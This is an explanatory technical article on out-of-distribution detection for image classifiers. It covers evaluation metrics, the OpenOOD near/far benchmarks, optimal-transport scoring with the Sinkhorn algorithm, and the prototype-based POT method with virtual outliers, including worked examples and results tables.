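# Out-of-distribution detection with optimal transport and virtual outliers, and the problem of inputs close to the training data

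## Unfamiliar inputs, nearness to the training data, and optimal transport

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most research on it concerns image classifiers. A classifier learns a fixed list of classes, such as a hundred kinds of animal, plant, vehicle and household object, and assigns every new image to one of them. Given a handwritten digit, it still returns one of its hundred labels, often with high confidence. A detector flags the digit as foreign, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person. This matters in fields such as medical diagnosis, where a confident wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

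An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In most experiments, OOD images show classes that are absent from the training set. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

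Some OOD inputs are much easier to detect than others. For a classifier trained only on dog breeds, an image of a house number is far-OOD, the easy kind, because it differs from the training images in nearly every respect. A wolf is near-OOD and harder to detect, because it differs from a dog in rather few respects and the classifier will tend to process the two alike. One approach to detecting near-OOD inputs scores each input by its transport cost to the class averages of the training data. Another generates artificial outliers to represent the region that the training data leave empty. *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Ke, Chen and colleagues, combines the two in a single detector.

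### Scores, features and prototypes

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, formally define one distribution as OOD relative to another if it concentrates its probability in regions where the other has almost none. A photograph of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals because the dataset's distribution gives no probability to cars and their labels. Their scheme goes by class, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a dog classifier. Other researchers, including Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count corrupted images as OOD too.

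Nearly every detector reduces an input x to one number, its OOD score S(x), and compares that number with a threshold. Inputs at or above the threshold count as OOD, the rest as ID. (Many papers flip the sign, so that familiar inputs score high. In the formulas below a high score means OOD.)

There is a known answer to what the best possible score would be. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive it from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It is the ratio

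p_ood(x) / p_id(x),

the density of OOD inputs at x divided by the density of ID inputs at x. At any given rate of false alarms, no other score catches more OOD inputs. The trouble is that nobody has either density. Training data give some hold on the denominator and none on the numerator. A detector can assume that OOD inputs fall evenly over the whole space, in which case only the scarcity of training data around x matters, and distance from those data becomes a natural score. Or it can use examples, real or invented, to represent the numerator, which is the job of synthetic outliers. Some assumption is unavoidable: Jaziri and colleagues point to recent impossibility results showing that no method can learn OOD detection in general without some structure that relates the two distributions.

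Detectors seldom measure distance between raw pixels. A neural classifier works in two stages. An encoder g turns the image into a feature vector g(x), a list of numbers (512 of them in ResNet-18, a small network common in benchmarks). A final linear layer then turns the feature vector into one number per class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits f_1, …, f_C into probabilities by dividing each exp(f_c) by the sum of all of them. Training tends to draw the feature vectors of one class together into a cluster, and the average of the cluster is the class's prototype:

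η_c = (1/N_c) · Σ g(x_i), summed over the N_c training images of class c.

Post-hoc methods add a score to a trained network without changing it, while training-time methods change how the network learns, sometimes using outlier images. Post-hoc methods need little computation and work on networks that somebody else trained. Retraining a large model can take too much computation to be practical and, as Ke and colleagues note, may lower its accuracy on the original task.

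Four post-hoc scores recur as baselines. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence, the probability of the top class, where a low value suggests an OOD input. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) use the energy, −log Σ exp(f_c), which reflects the overall size of the logits, while softmax cancels it out. In one of their examples, a familiar image and an OOD image of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) measure the Mahalanobis distance from the feature vector to the closest class average, which accounts for how widely the features vary and how they correlate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) use the distance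 to the k-th nearest training feature vector, after rescaling all vectors to length one.

The last two scores differ in what they assume about the shape of the clusters. Lee and colleagues treat each class as a bell-shaped cloud around its average, with the same spread for every class. Sun and colleagues ran a standard normality test on the feature vectors of each class, and the test rejected the bell shape. Their own score assumes no shape, but it requires keeping the feature vectors of the training set, while the Mahalanobis score requires only the class averages and one covariance matrix.

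### Two measures of success

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies, so AUROC does not depend on any one threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

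A toy case makes the relation between them concrete. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores one with mean d and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is then normal with mean d and variance 2, so that

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs sits at 1.645. An OOD score falls below it with probability

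FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d).

| Gap d between the means | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% |
| 3 | 98% | 9% |

At an AUROC of 92%, more than a third of the OOD inputs still get through. At d = 1, the detector does clearly better than chance, but it is nearly useless as a filter because it lets through three in four OOD inputs.

Real scores are not normally distributed, so two detectors can have the same AUROC but different FPR95 values. On the near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, Ke and colleagues report nearly the same AUROC, 80.2%, for softmax confidence and nearest-neighbour distance. Their FPR95 values are 54.8% and 61.2%. The two detectors rank the images about equally well overall, but nearest-neighbour distance places more OOD images below the threshold that keeps 95% of the ID images.

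FPR95 values from different papers are not always comparable, because authors disagree about which class is "positive". Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs, as above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two numbers are equal in the toy case by symmetry, but if the OOD scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the first definition gives 25% and the second 61% for the same detector on the same data. AUROC does not depend on which class is positive, since swapping the labels and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

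Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, though this matters a great deal in deployment. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs produces about fifty false alarms for every OOD input.

### Near and far in the OpenOOD benchmark

OpenOOD, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, supplies the usual test sets. For each ID dataset, it groups the OOD datasets into near and far. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near-OOD samples as closer to the ID classes in meaning or appearance, and far-OOD samples as differing more substantially. New work still uses OpenOOD. For example, *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) evaluates 38 pretrained networks on each of OpenOOD's benchmarks.

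| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in a hundred classes. CIFAR-10 has ten other classes and comes from the same parent collection, so the style hardly differs and the class is almost the only clue that an image is out of distribution. Tiny ImageNet also contains images of objects. The far sets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365), which all differ from CIFAR-100 in both low-level statistics and meaning. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with CIFAR classes.

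ImageNet-1k is much larger, with 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes. Its near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection behind ImageNet-1k, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD sets are plant photographs from iNaturalist, the same surface patterns as before, and OpenImage-O, a selection from a broad public image collection. Dataset construction is error-prone, and *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that an older ImageNet protocol includes an "OOD" photograph that is also in ImageNet's validation set.

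*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a simpler way to create near-OOD data, which is to leave some classes out of training and test on those. Zhang and colleagues agree that this suits the study of near-OOD detection, since the left-out images share the style of the rest. But they object that separating six CIFAR-10 classes from the other four is a small problem that doesn't resemble the open world.

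"Near" and "far" mean different things in the two rows of the table. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets by content. For ImageNet, they found no clear semantic dividing line because the thousand classes were so diverse, so they sorted the datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also describes this split as one of detection difficulty. Near-OOD images are therefore harder on ImageNet more or less by construction, whereas on CIFAR this is an empirical claim, and the baseline scores show that it can fail. The table gives the baselines' AUROC in per cent.

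| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1k, near | ImageNet-1k, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 80.9 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.7 | 69.4 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 80.2 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

These figures come from Zhang and colleagues, except the nearest-neighbour figure for the near sets of CIFAR-100, which comes from Ke and colleagues, who used the OpenOOD implementation. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence and energy both do slightly better on the near sets than on the far ones. Digits and textures look far from the training data to a person, but they do not reliably lower the classifier's confidence.

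On ImageNet, every score does 9 to 19 points worse on the near sets than on the far sets, and the two distance scores lose the most. Nearest-neighbour distance is the best of the four on the far sets but falls behind softmax confidence and energy on the near sets, where Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing. This is roughly what we should expect if near-OOD images land inside or beside the clusters of the training classes, because their distance from the training data then carries little information. Jaziri and colleagues give a related explanation, that classifiers learn to tell the known classes apart but are not trained to judge whether an input belongs to the training distribution. This hurts detection most where OOD samples occupy ambiguous regions of feature space.

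Across the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on ImageNet-1k, performance on the near sets improved along with performance on the far sets, but more slowly. No method was best on every test. Outlier exposure, a training-time method, is an exception to the slow progress on near-OOD images. It penalises confident answers on a large set of real outlier images, in this case from 597 ImageNet classes that overlap neither with CIFAR nor with the test sets. On CIFAR-100 it reached an AUROC of 88.3% on the near sets, compared with at most about 81% for post-hoc scores, but its 81.4% on the far sets was unremarkable. A plausible reason is that the training outliers were photographs of objects, like the near test sets and unlike the digits and textures in the far sets. If so, where the outliers lie matters more than simply having some.

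The choice of data also affects tuning. Many detectors have adjustable settings, which earlier researchers often tuned on the test data. OpenOOD reserves separate images for tuning. For CIFAR, it uses 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that are left out of the test. This is an improvement, but these images are still in the style of one of the two near-OOD test sets, and in deployment there is no guarantee that the tuning images will resemble the unfamiliar inputs. For ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set.

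### Optimal transport

The baseline scores treat each test input separately. Optimal transport compares two whole sets of points by measuring the least work needed to move mass so that the first set becomes the second.

Take n source points with masses μ_1, …, μ_n and m target points with masses ν_1, …, ν_m, both adding up to one. Let E_ij be the cost of moving one unit of mass from source i to target j, usually the distance between them. A transport plan is a table γ with n rows and m columns, in which the entry γ_ij ≥ 0 says how much mass travels from i to j. Two sets of constraints, the marginal constraints, tie the plan to the masses:

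Σ_j γ_ij = μ_i for every source i, and Σ_i γ_ij = ν_j for every target j.

A transport plan must move all the mass from each source and deliver to each target exactly the mass assigned to it. The optimal plan minimises the total transport cost Σ_ij E_ij γ_ij.

Monge's older version of the problem sends all the mass of each source to a single target, which can be impossible because one source cannot serve two targets without splitting its mass. Kantorovich allowed splitting in 1942, which *Optimal transport meets speech* (2026) treats as the beginning of the modern theory. With splitting, a solution always exists for finite sets of points, and the problem becomes a linear program, which minimises a linear cost under linear constraints. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) points out that such a program may have more than one solution. *Learning Optimal Transport Plans Via Autoregressive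 Token Regression* (2026) cites the standard result that, for n sources and m targets, there is always a sparse optimal plan with at most n + m − 1 nonzero entries, so most pairs of points exchange no mass.

Solving the linear program exactly is slow. For two sets of d points each, the worst-case effort grows like d³ log d, which Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, considered prohibitive beyond a few hundred points. Cuturi's remedy was to change the problem slightly. Entropic regularization subtracts a multiple of the plan's entropy from its cost:

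minimise Σ_ij E_ij γ_ij − λ h(γ), where h(γ) = −Σ_ij γ_ij log γ_ij.

Entropy is high when a plan spreads its mass over many entries, so the new term favours diffuse plans, and λ > 0 sets how strongly. As λ approaches zero the ordinary problem returns. As λ grows without limit, distance ceases to matter and the plan tends to γ_ij = μ_i ν_j, in which every source serves every target in proportion to its mass. (Cuturi's own λ is the inverse of this one.)

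The benefit is that the solution now has a simple form. Setting the derivative with respect to γ_ij to zero, with one multiplier for each marginal constraint, makes log γ_ij equal to −E_ij/λ plus a term that depends only on i plus a term that depends only on j. Hence

γ_ij = a_i K_ij b_j, with K = exp(−E/λ) taken entry by entry.

Instead of n × m unknown entries there are only the n numbers in a and the m numbers in b. The Sinkhorn algorithm (Sinkhorn–Knopp in full) finds them by alternating two updates, with the divisions again taken entry by entry:

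a = μ/(Kb), then b = ν/(Kᵀa).

The first update rescales the rows of the plan so that each source ships the right amount. The second does the same for the columns, which throws the row totals off slightly, so the two updates repeat until both sets of constraints hold. Each step multiplies a matrix by a vector, which graphics processors do quickly, and Cuturi measured the method running several orders of magnitude faster than exact solvers.

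A small example shows how this applies to detection. Two prototypes lie on a line at 0 and 4, each with mass 1/2, and four test inputs lie at 0.2, 0.4, 4.1 and 7, each with mass 1/4. Only the input at 7 is far from both prototypes. The optimal plan moves the mass at 0 to the inputs at 0.2 and 0.4, and the mass at 4 to those at 4.1 and 7. This plan has four nonzero entries, within the limit of 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. Each input's share of the total transport cost is its mass times the distance that mass travelled, which is 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.05 for the input at 0.2 and 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 for the input at 7. With regularization, each input receives some mass from both prototypes, and its share becomes the sum of E_ij γ_ij over the two.

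| Input | Cost share, no regularization | λ = 1 | λ very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 4.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.25 |

The outsider stands out in every column, but the relative gap shrinks from one column to the next. In the last column the transport plan does not depend on distance, and each cost is a quarter of the input's average distance from the two prototypes.

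At λ = 1, the first round of the algorithm starts from b = (1, 1, 1, 1). The first update gives a ≈ (0.33, 0.50), and the second gives b ≈ (0.88, 1.06, 0.55, 9.96). The last factor is large because the input at 7 is far from both prototypes, so its entries in K are tiny, but its column must add up to 1/4. After this round, each column adds up to exactly 1/4, but the prototypes' rows add up to 0.482 and 0.518 instead of 1/2 each. After about thirty more rounds, both row sums are within 0.001 of 1/2.

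The marginal constraints also make an input's cost depend on the other inputs. If the second input moves from 0.4 to 3.9, three of the four inputs are nearer to the prototype at 4. The prototype at 0 must still send out half of all the mass, but only one input is close to it. The lowest-cost option is to send the remaining quarter to the input at 3.9, whose cost share becomes 1/4 × 3.9 = 0.975. The outsider's share stays at 0.75, so the input at 3.9 now has the highest cost of the four, even though it is only 0.1 from a prototype.

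## Scoring inputs by their transport cost to the training data

In the example above, an input right beside a prototype got the highest cost of the four because of where the other inputs lay. Researchers who favour transport see this dependence on other inputs as its main advantage. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual distance scores leave information unused. Nearest-neighbour distance depends on one pair of points at a time. Mahalanobis distance uses the whole training distribution but assumes it is bell-shaped. Neither uses the other test inputs, although a deployed system often has many available. The paper mentions continual learning, where a model keeps learning from a stream of data that changes over time.

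Ke and colleagues explain most clearly why transport cost can help identify OOD inputs. If a batch of test inputs contained only ID images, its feature vectors would follow the same distribution as those of the training data, and the cost of transporting one set onto the other would be low. The cost is higher when the batch also contains OOD images, and Ke and colleagues attribute most of the increase to those images. A large share of the total cost therefore suggests that an input is OOD.

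Transport also accounts for the geometry of the feature space, unlike many other measures of difference between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, is infinite for two distributions that do not overlap, whether they are close together or far apart. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *WOOD*, point out that the Wasserstein distance still gives a meaningful answer in such cases. The Wasserstein distance is the optimal transport cost when the cost of moving mass is a distance, so for two single points it is the distance between them. The calculation also does not assume a Gaussian or any other shape, because it uses the feature vectors directly, as points with masses. This is an advantage over the Mahalanobis score, since Sun and colleagues' normality test rejected the Gaussian shape.

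The argument's weak point is its assumption that the ID inputs in a batch, taken as a set, resemble the training data, including in their class proportions. If a classifier with a hundred classes receives a batch of only dogs, the batch differs greatly from the training data even though it contains no OOD inputs, and the marginal constraints still force the other ninety-nine prototypes to send their mass to dogs. The argument is therefore strongest for large batches with a typical mix of classes, which the benchmarks supply.

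### Earlier uses of transport

Transport entered OOD detection in a more modest role. Wang and colleagues apply it to the classifier's output and not to its feature vectors. A softmax output is itself a distribution, with mass p_k on class k, and their score is the lowest cost of moving all of that mass onto a single class. In the simpler of their two versions, moving a unit of mass between any two different classes costs 1. Moving everything onto class k then costs 1 − p_k, because the mass already there stays put, and the cheapest class to choose is the one with the highest probability. The score is therefore

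1 − max p_k,

which is softmax confidence with the sign reversed. Transport adds nothing to the score in this version. (The other version uses prices that depend on the output itself, which makes the score highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. It performed about as well.)

Unlike the softmax baseline, WOOD trains the network on labelled ID images and auxiliary OOD images at the same time, with a loss function that favours a high score on the OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, Wang and colleagues report that the detector accepted 0.05% of the OOD images as ID, against 15.9% for ODIN, an older post-hoc score that rescales the softmax. However, the auxiliary images seem to have come from the same datasets as the test images, and house numbers should be easy to detect for a network that has trained on other house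 numbers as outliers.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) address a different problem. Extra unlabelled images are easy to collect, but they usually include both ID and OOD images, which are slow to sort by hand. Their method uses a transport plan to assign all the training images, labelled and unlabelled, to clusters. If one known class makes up a large enough share of a cluster, the unlabelled images in that cluster join the labelled data. The network learns to spread its predictions evenly across the known classes for the remaining unlabelled images. Lu and colleagues found that an earlier method, which used k-means clustering instead, correctly labelled fewer than 1% of the unlabelled ID images in each pass through the data.

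With CIFAR-100 as the labelled data, the transport scheme cut the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 75.5% to 41.1%. AUROC rose much less, from 79.6% to 82.4%. However, the scheme uses transport only during training. At test time, Lu and colleagues score an input by the energy of its logits, with a temperature that smooths the values. Their results are evidence that transport can sort training data well, but don't show whether transport cost is a good OOD score.

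*Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function* (Gao, He and Pu, 2025) uses optimal transport to compute the score, but it scores each input alone. Its method, OTOD, rescales the feature vector to length one, treats it as a distribution, measures its Wasserstein distance to a mean vector and to a vector of zeros, and keeps the smaller distance. OTOD does the same with the logits and the softmax probabilities, then averages the three results. It uses no training data at test time, so the score contains no information about where the clusters of the known classes lie.

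With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a ResNet-18 network, Gao and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 34.5% for OTOD, against 38.7% for softmax confidence, the best of their seven baselines. OTOD did slightly worse than softmax confidence on the harder task of detecting CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on CIFAR-100. Its FPR95 was 59.4%, compared with 59.1% for softmax confidence and 58.6% for GEN, a score based on a generalized entropy of the softmax probabilities. Of the features, logits and probabilities that OTOD uses, the features were the least useful. The average AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 74.5% with features alone and 80.0% with all three.

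None of these methods tests the argument for transport as its advocates state it, since none of them compares a set of test inputs with the training data at test time. (Neither Lu and colleagues' scheme nor OTOD should be confused with *OT-DETECTOR* (2025), which applies transport to zero-shot detection, where the detector has had no training on the ID classes.)

### The entropy of an input's column

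Feng and colleagues were the first of the researchers discussed here to transport a whole set of test inputs to the training data. They give every training feature vector the same mass and every test input the same mass, rescale all the vectors to length one, and compute a transport plan with entropic regularization. The transport cost between two vectors is their cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

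Their score ignores the transport cost and uses the plan itself. Each test input j has a column in the plan, which lists how much mass it receives from each training vector i. Dividing the column by its total turns it into a probability distribution,

p(i | j) = γ_ij / ν_j,

and the OOD score is the entropy of that distribution,

H_j = −Σ_i p(i | j) log p(i | j).

The entropy is low if nearly all of an input's mass comes from a few training vectors, and high if it comes from all over the training set. Inputs with low entropy count as ID and those with high entropy as OOD. The method assumes that a picture of a known class, unlike one of an unknown class, has a clear counterpart in the training data.

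The form of the regularized plan explains why this should work. Substituting γ_ij = a_i K_ij b_j into the definition gives

p(i | j) = a_i exp(−E_ij/λ) / Σ_k a_k exp(−E_kj/λ).

An ID input is much closer to the training vectors of its own class than to the rest, so a few exponential terms make up most of the sum. An OOD input tends to be about equally far from many classes, so the terms are all of similar size.

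The factors a_i strengthen the effect, and the other test inputs influence the column only through them. Every training vector has to send out its full share of mass. If many ID test inputs lie close to a training vector, they absorb its mass easily and a_i stays small, but if few do, a_i has to grow until all the mass is assigned. Much of this leftover mass goes to test inputs that have no close counterpart in the training set, and it comes from many parts of that set. Feng and colleagues describe this as the ID inputs outcompeting the OOD inputs.

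The formula also shows a limitation of the entropy score, which depends on the differences between an input's distances and not on how large they are. Adding the same amount to every distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the column does not change. In the earlier example of four inputs on a line, the inputs at 4.1 and 7 are both 4 units further from the prototype at 0 than from the prototype at 4. Their columns are therefore identical for every λ, and they get the same entropy score even though the input at 4.1 is beside a prototype and the one at 7 is the outsider. An outsider at 2, midway between the prototypes, would be easy to detect. The problem should be milder with many classes spread around a sphere, because an input far from its nearest class is then usually about equally far from most of the others.

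The score depends heavily on the regularization strength λ. As λ grows, every column tends towards an even distribution over the N training vectors and the entropy tends to log N for all inputs, which makes the score useless. Feng and colleagues prove this limit and observe in their experiments that the score performs worse as λ grows. They use λ = 0.1 for networks trained with labels and λ = 0.5 for networks trained without them.

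Their hardest test uses CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and they ran it on networks trained in different ways. Cross-entropy is the standard objective for classifiers. Contrastive training pulls the feature vectors of similar images together and pushes the others apart. Images count as similar if they share a label (supervised) or are altered copies of one image (unsupervised). The values are in per cent.

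| Training | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis distance | 61.9 | 91.0 |
| Cross-entropy | Nearest-neighbour distance | 76.9 | 81.8 |
| Cross-entropy | Column entropy | 80.6 | 79.7 |
| Supervised contrastive | Mahalanobis distance | 68.0 | 87.9 |
| Supervised contrastive | Nearest-neighbour distance | 70.1 | 85.9 |
| Supervised contrastive | Column entropy | 84.2 | 77.0 |
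| Unsupervised contrastive | Mahalanobis distance | 67.3 | 88.7 |
| Unsupervised contrastive | Column entropy | 79.9 | 79.5 |

Feng and colleagues emphasise a gain of 14 points in AUROC over nearest-neighbour distance with supervised contrastive training. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because nearest-neighbour distance did worse on that network than on the one with ordinary training. The gain is about 7 points when each score is computed on the network where it does best, and under 4 points when both are computed on the network with ordinary training.

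The FPR95 results are less encouraging, as even the best version accepts 77% of the OOD images. For the same pair of datasets, Ke and colleagues report an FPR95 of 58.9% for plain softmax confidence, at a lower AUROC of 78.5%. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide. A plausible explanation is that some ID images fall between two or more known classes. Their mass comes from several clusters, so they also have high entropy, and a threshold high enough to accept them also accepts many OOD images.

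The effect of transport looks larger in an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Without transport, AUROC on this task fell from 84.2% to 54.4%, barely better than guessing. But nearest-neighbour distance, which doesn't use transport either, reached 70.1% on the same kind of network. The ablated version was therefore a weak baseline, and the 30-point drop is not a fair measure of what transport adds to distance.

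The gains were often larger on other OOD datasets. With ordinary training on CIFAR-100, the entropy score had an FPR95 of 2.4% on house numbers, compared with 61.0% for nearest-neighbour distance. On Tiny ImageNet, the other near-OOD set for CIFAR-100, the entropy score had an AUROC of 94.7% and nearest-neighbour distance had 84.0%. After contrastive training these figures were 88.3% and 86.3%, so the benefit depends heavily on the underlying network. In these experiments the score used the whole test set at once. When Feng and colleagues split the test set into batches, the entropy score still beat Mahalanobis distance on the CIFAR-10 task as long as each batch held more than 32 inputs.

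With 50,000 training images and 20,000 test images, the transport plan has a billion entries. Feng and colleagues measured about 64 seconds for the whole computation, roughly the same as for nearest-neighbour search. However, the amount of computation grows with the size of the training set, and ImageNet-1k's is much larger.

### The prototype-based method, step by step

POT, short for prototype-based optimal transport, shrinks the problem by replacing the training images with one prototype per class. Several of Feng's co-authors also worked on POT, which Ke and colleagues published in August 2025. It returns to transport cost as the score and adds virtual outliers. It works as follows:

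1. Compute the prototype η_i of each class i, and give it a mass equal to the class's share of the training images.
2. Take a batch of m test inputs (512 by default), compute the feature vector z_j of each, and give each one mass 1/m.
3. Set E_ij to the ordinary straight-line distance between η_i and z_j, and run the Sinkhorn algorithm to get a transport plan γ.
4. Add up each input's share of the cost, T_j = Σ_i E_ij γ_ij.
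5. Compute the mean M of the feature vectors in the batch, and create one virtual outlier for each prototype, η_i* = η_i + ω(M − η_i), with ω above 1.
6. Transport the virtual outliers to the same batch, and add up each input's share of this second cost, T_j*.
7. Score each input by T_j − T_j*. A high score means OOD.

Using prototypes greatly reduces the computation. With a hundred classes and 512 inputs, the transport plan has 51,200 entries, and the computation grows linearly with batch size. Ke and colleagues considered using a random sample of training images instead, but rejected it because a small sample can miss whole classes. ID inputs from a missing class would then have no nearby training images to receive mass from, and would look out-of-distribution.

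The opposite mismatch remains when a batch lacks classes that have prototypes. A batch of 512 inputs cannot contain all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, so at least 488 prototypes must send all their mass to inputs of other classes or to OOD inputs. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal constraints can cause problems when ID inputs are sparse.

The paper gives this as one reason for the virtual outliers. The main reason is that near-OOD inputs lie close to the prototypes, so T_j is too low to detect them by itself. If the method also had points in the region where OOD inputs lie, it could compare an input's distance to those points with its distance to the prototypes. This comparison would roughly approximate the ideal ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x).

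The formula for the virtual outliers contains a misprint in both Ke and colleagues' preprint and the conference version. It reads η_i* = η_i + ω(M − η_i) + η_i ∈ P, where P is the set of prototypes. The second "+ η_i" does not belong there. The end of the formula should simply say that the rule applies to each η_i in P, which agrees with the general formula for extrapolation that Ke and colleagues give just before it. Anyone who implemented the printed version literally would add each prototype twice and get points off the line through the prototype and the mean. (The entropy term in their objective also lacks its minus sign, but the Sinkhorn updates that they derive from it are correct.)

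With ω = 1, every virtual outlier would coincide with the batch mean. A larger ω pushes each one past the mean, away from its prototype. We can rewrite the rule as

η_i* = M + (ω − 1)(M − η_i),

which shows that the virtual outliers are a mirror image of the prototypes, reflected through the batch mean and scaled by ω − 1. The mean of a mixed batch lies between the average of its ID inputs and the average of its OOD inputs. So the mirror image should lie towards the OOD side, provided that the batch contains enough OOD inputs and that they pull the mean in a common direction.

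A small example without regularization shows what the virtual outliers do. Two prototypes are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), each with mass 1/2. The batch has two ID inputs, one at each prototype, and two OOD inputs, both at (2, 1). Each input has mass 1/4, and the batch mean is (2, 0.5).

In the first transport plan, each ID input receives its mass from a prototype at the same position, so its cost is zero. Each outsider is √5 ≈ 2.24 from both prototypes, so its cost is 2.24/4 = 0.559. With ω = 1.2, the virtual outliers are at (2.4, 0.6) and (1.6, 0.6). Each is 0.57 from the outsiders and 1.71 from the nearest ID input, which gives T* = 0.141 for the outsiders and 0.427 for the ID inputs. Subtracting T* lowers the ID scores more than the outsiders' scores, so the gap between them widens.

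| | No virtual outliers | ω = 1.2 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each ID input | 0 | −0.427 | −0.250 |
| Score of each outsider | 0.559 | 0.418 | 0.059 |
| Gap | 0.559 | 0.845 | 0.309 |

With ω = 2, the virtual outliers move to (4, 1) and (0, 1). Their average is exactly where the outsiders are, but each one is 2 units from the outsiders and only 1 unit from an ID input. The subtraction therefore lowers the outsiders' scores more than the ID inputs' scores, and the gap is smaller than it was without virtual outliers. This happens whenever ω is above about 1.57. All three settings separate the inputs perfectly here, but with noisier feature vectors a narrow gap would mean more errors.

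Ke and colleagues therefore tune ω along with λ on a validation set that includes OOD images. In the toy example the gap is widest when ω is just above 1, but on ImageNet-1k they found that a moderate value worked best. They explain that a low ω leaves the virtual outliers too close to the ID inputs, while a high ω takes them so far from everything that the costs T* no longer distinguish one input from another.

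As λ increased, AUROC first rose and then fell, much as it did with the entropy score. It then levelled off, whereas the entropy score becomes useless at large λ. Transport costs still differ between inputs at large λ, as they did in the earlier example of four inputs on a line.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k

Ke and colleagues compared POT with 21 other post-hoc methods on the OpenOOD test sets. On CIFAR-100 they averaged the results over three separately trained ResNet-18 networks. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent, with the best baseline for each row.

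| OOD dataset | POT | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 41.63 | 58.65 (GEN) |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 46.94 | 49.50 (RMDS) |
| **Near average** | 44.28 | 54.23 (GEN) |
| MNIST (far) | 0.98 | 0.01 (DDE) |
| SVHN (far) | 2.13 | 0.23 (DDE) |
| Textures (far) | 25.56 | 40.19 (NAC-UE) |
| Places365 (far) | 28.74 | 52.34 (DDE) |
| **Far average** | 14.35 | 23.22 (DDE) |

RMDS is a corrected form of the Mahalanobis score. NAC-UE measures how typical the network's neuron activity is compared with training. Dual divergence estimation (DDE) estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test inputs and the ID data, so it also uses the test inputs as a population.

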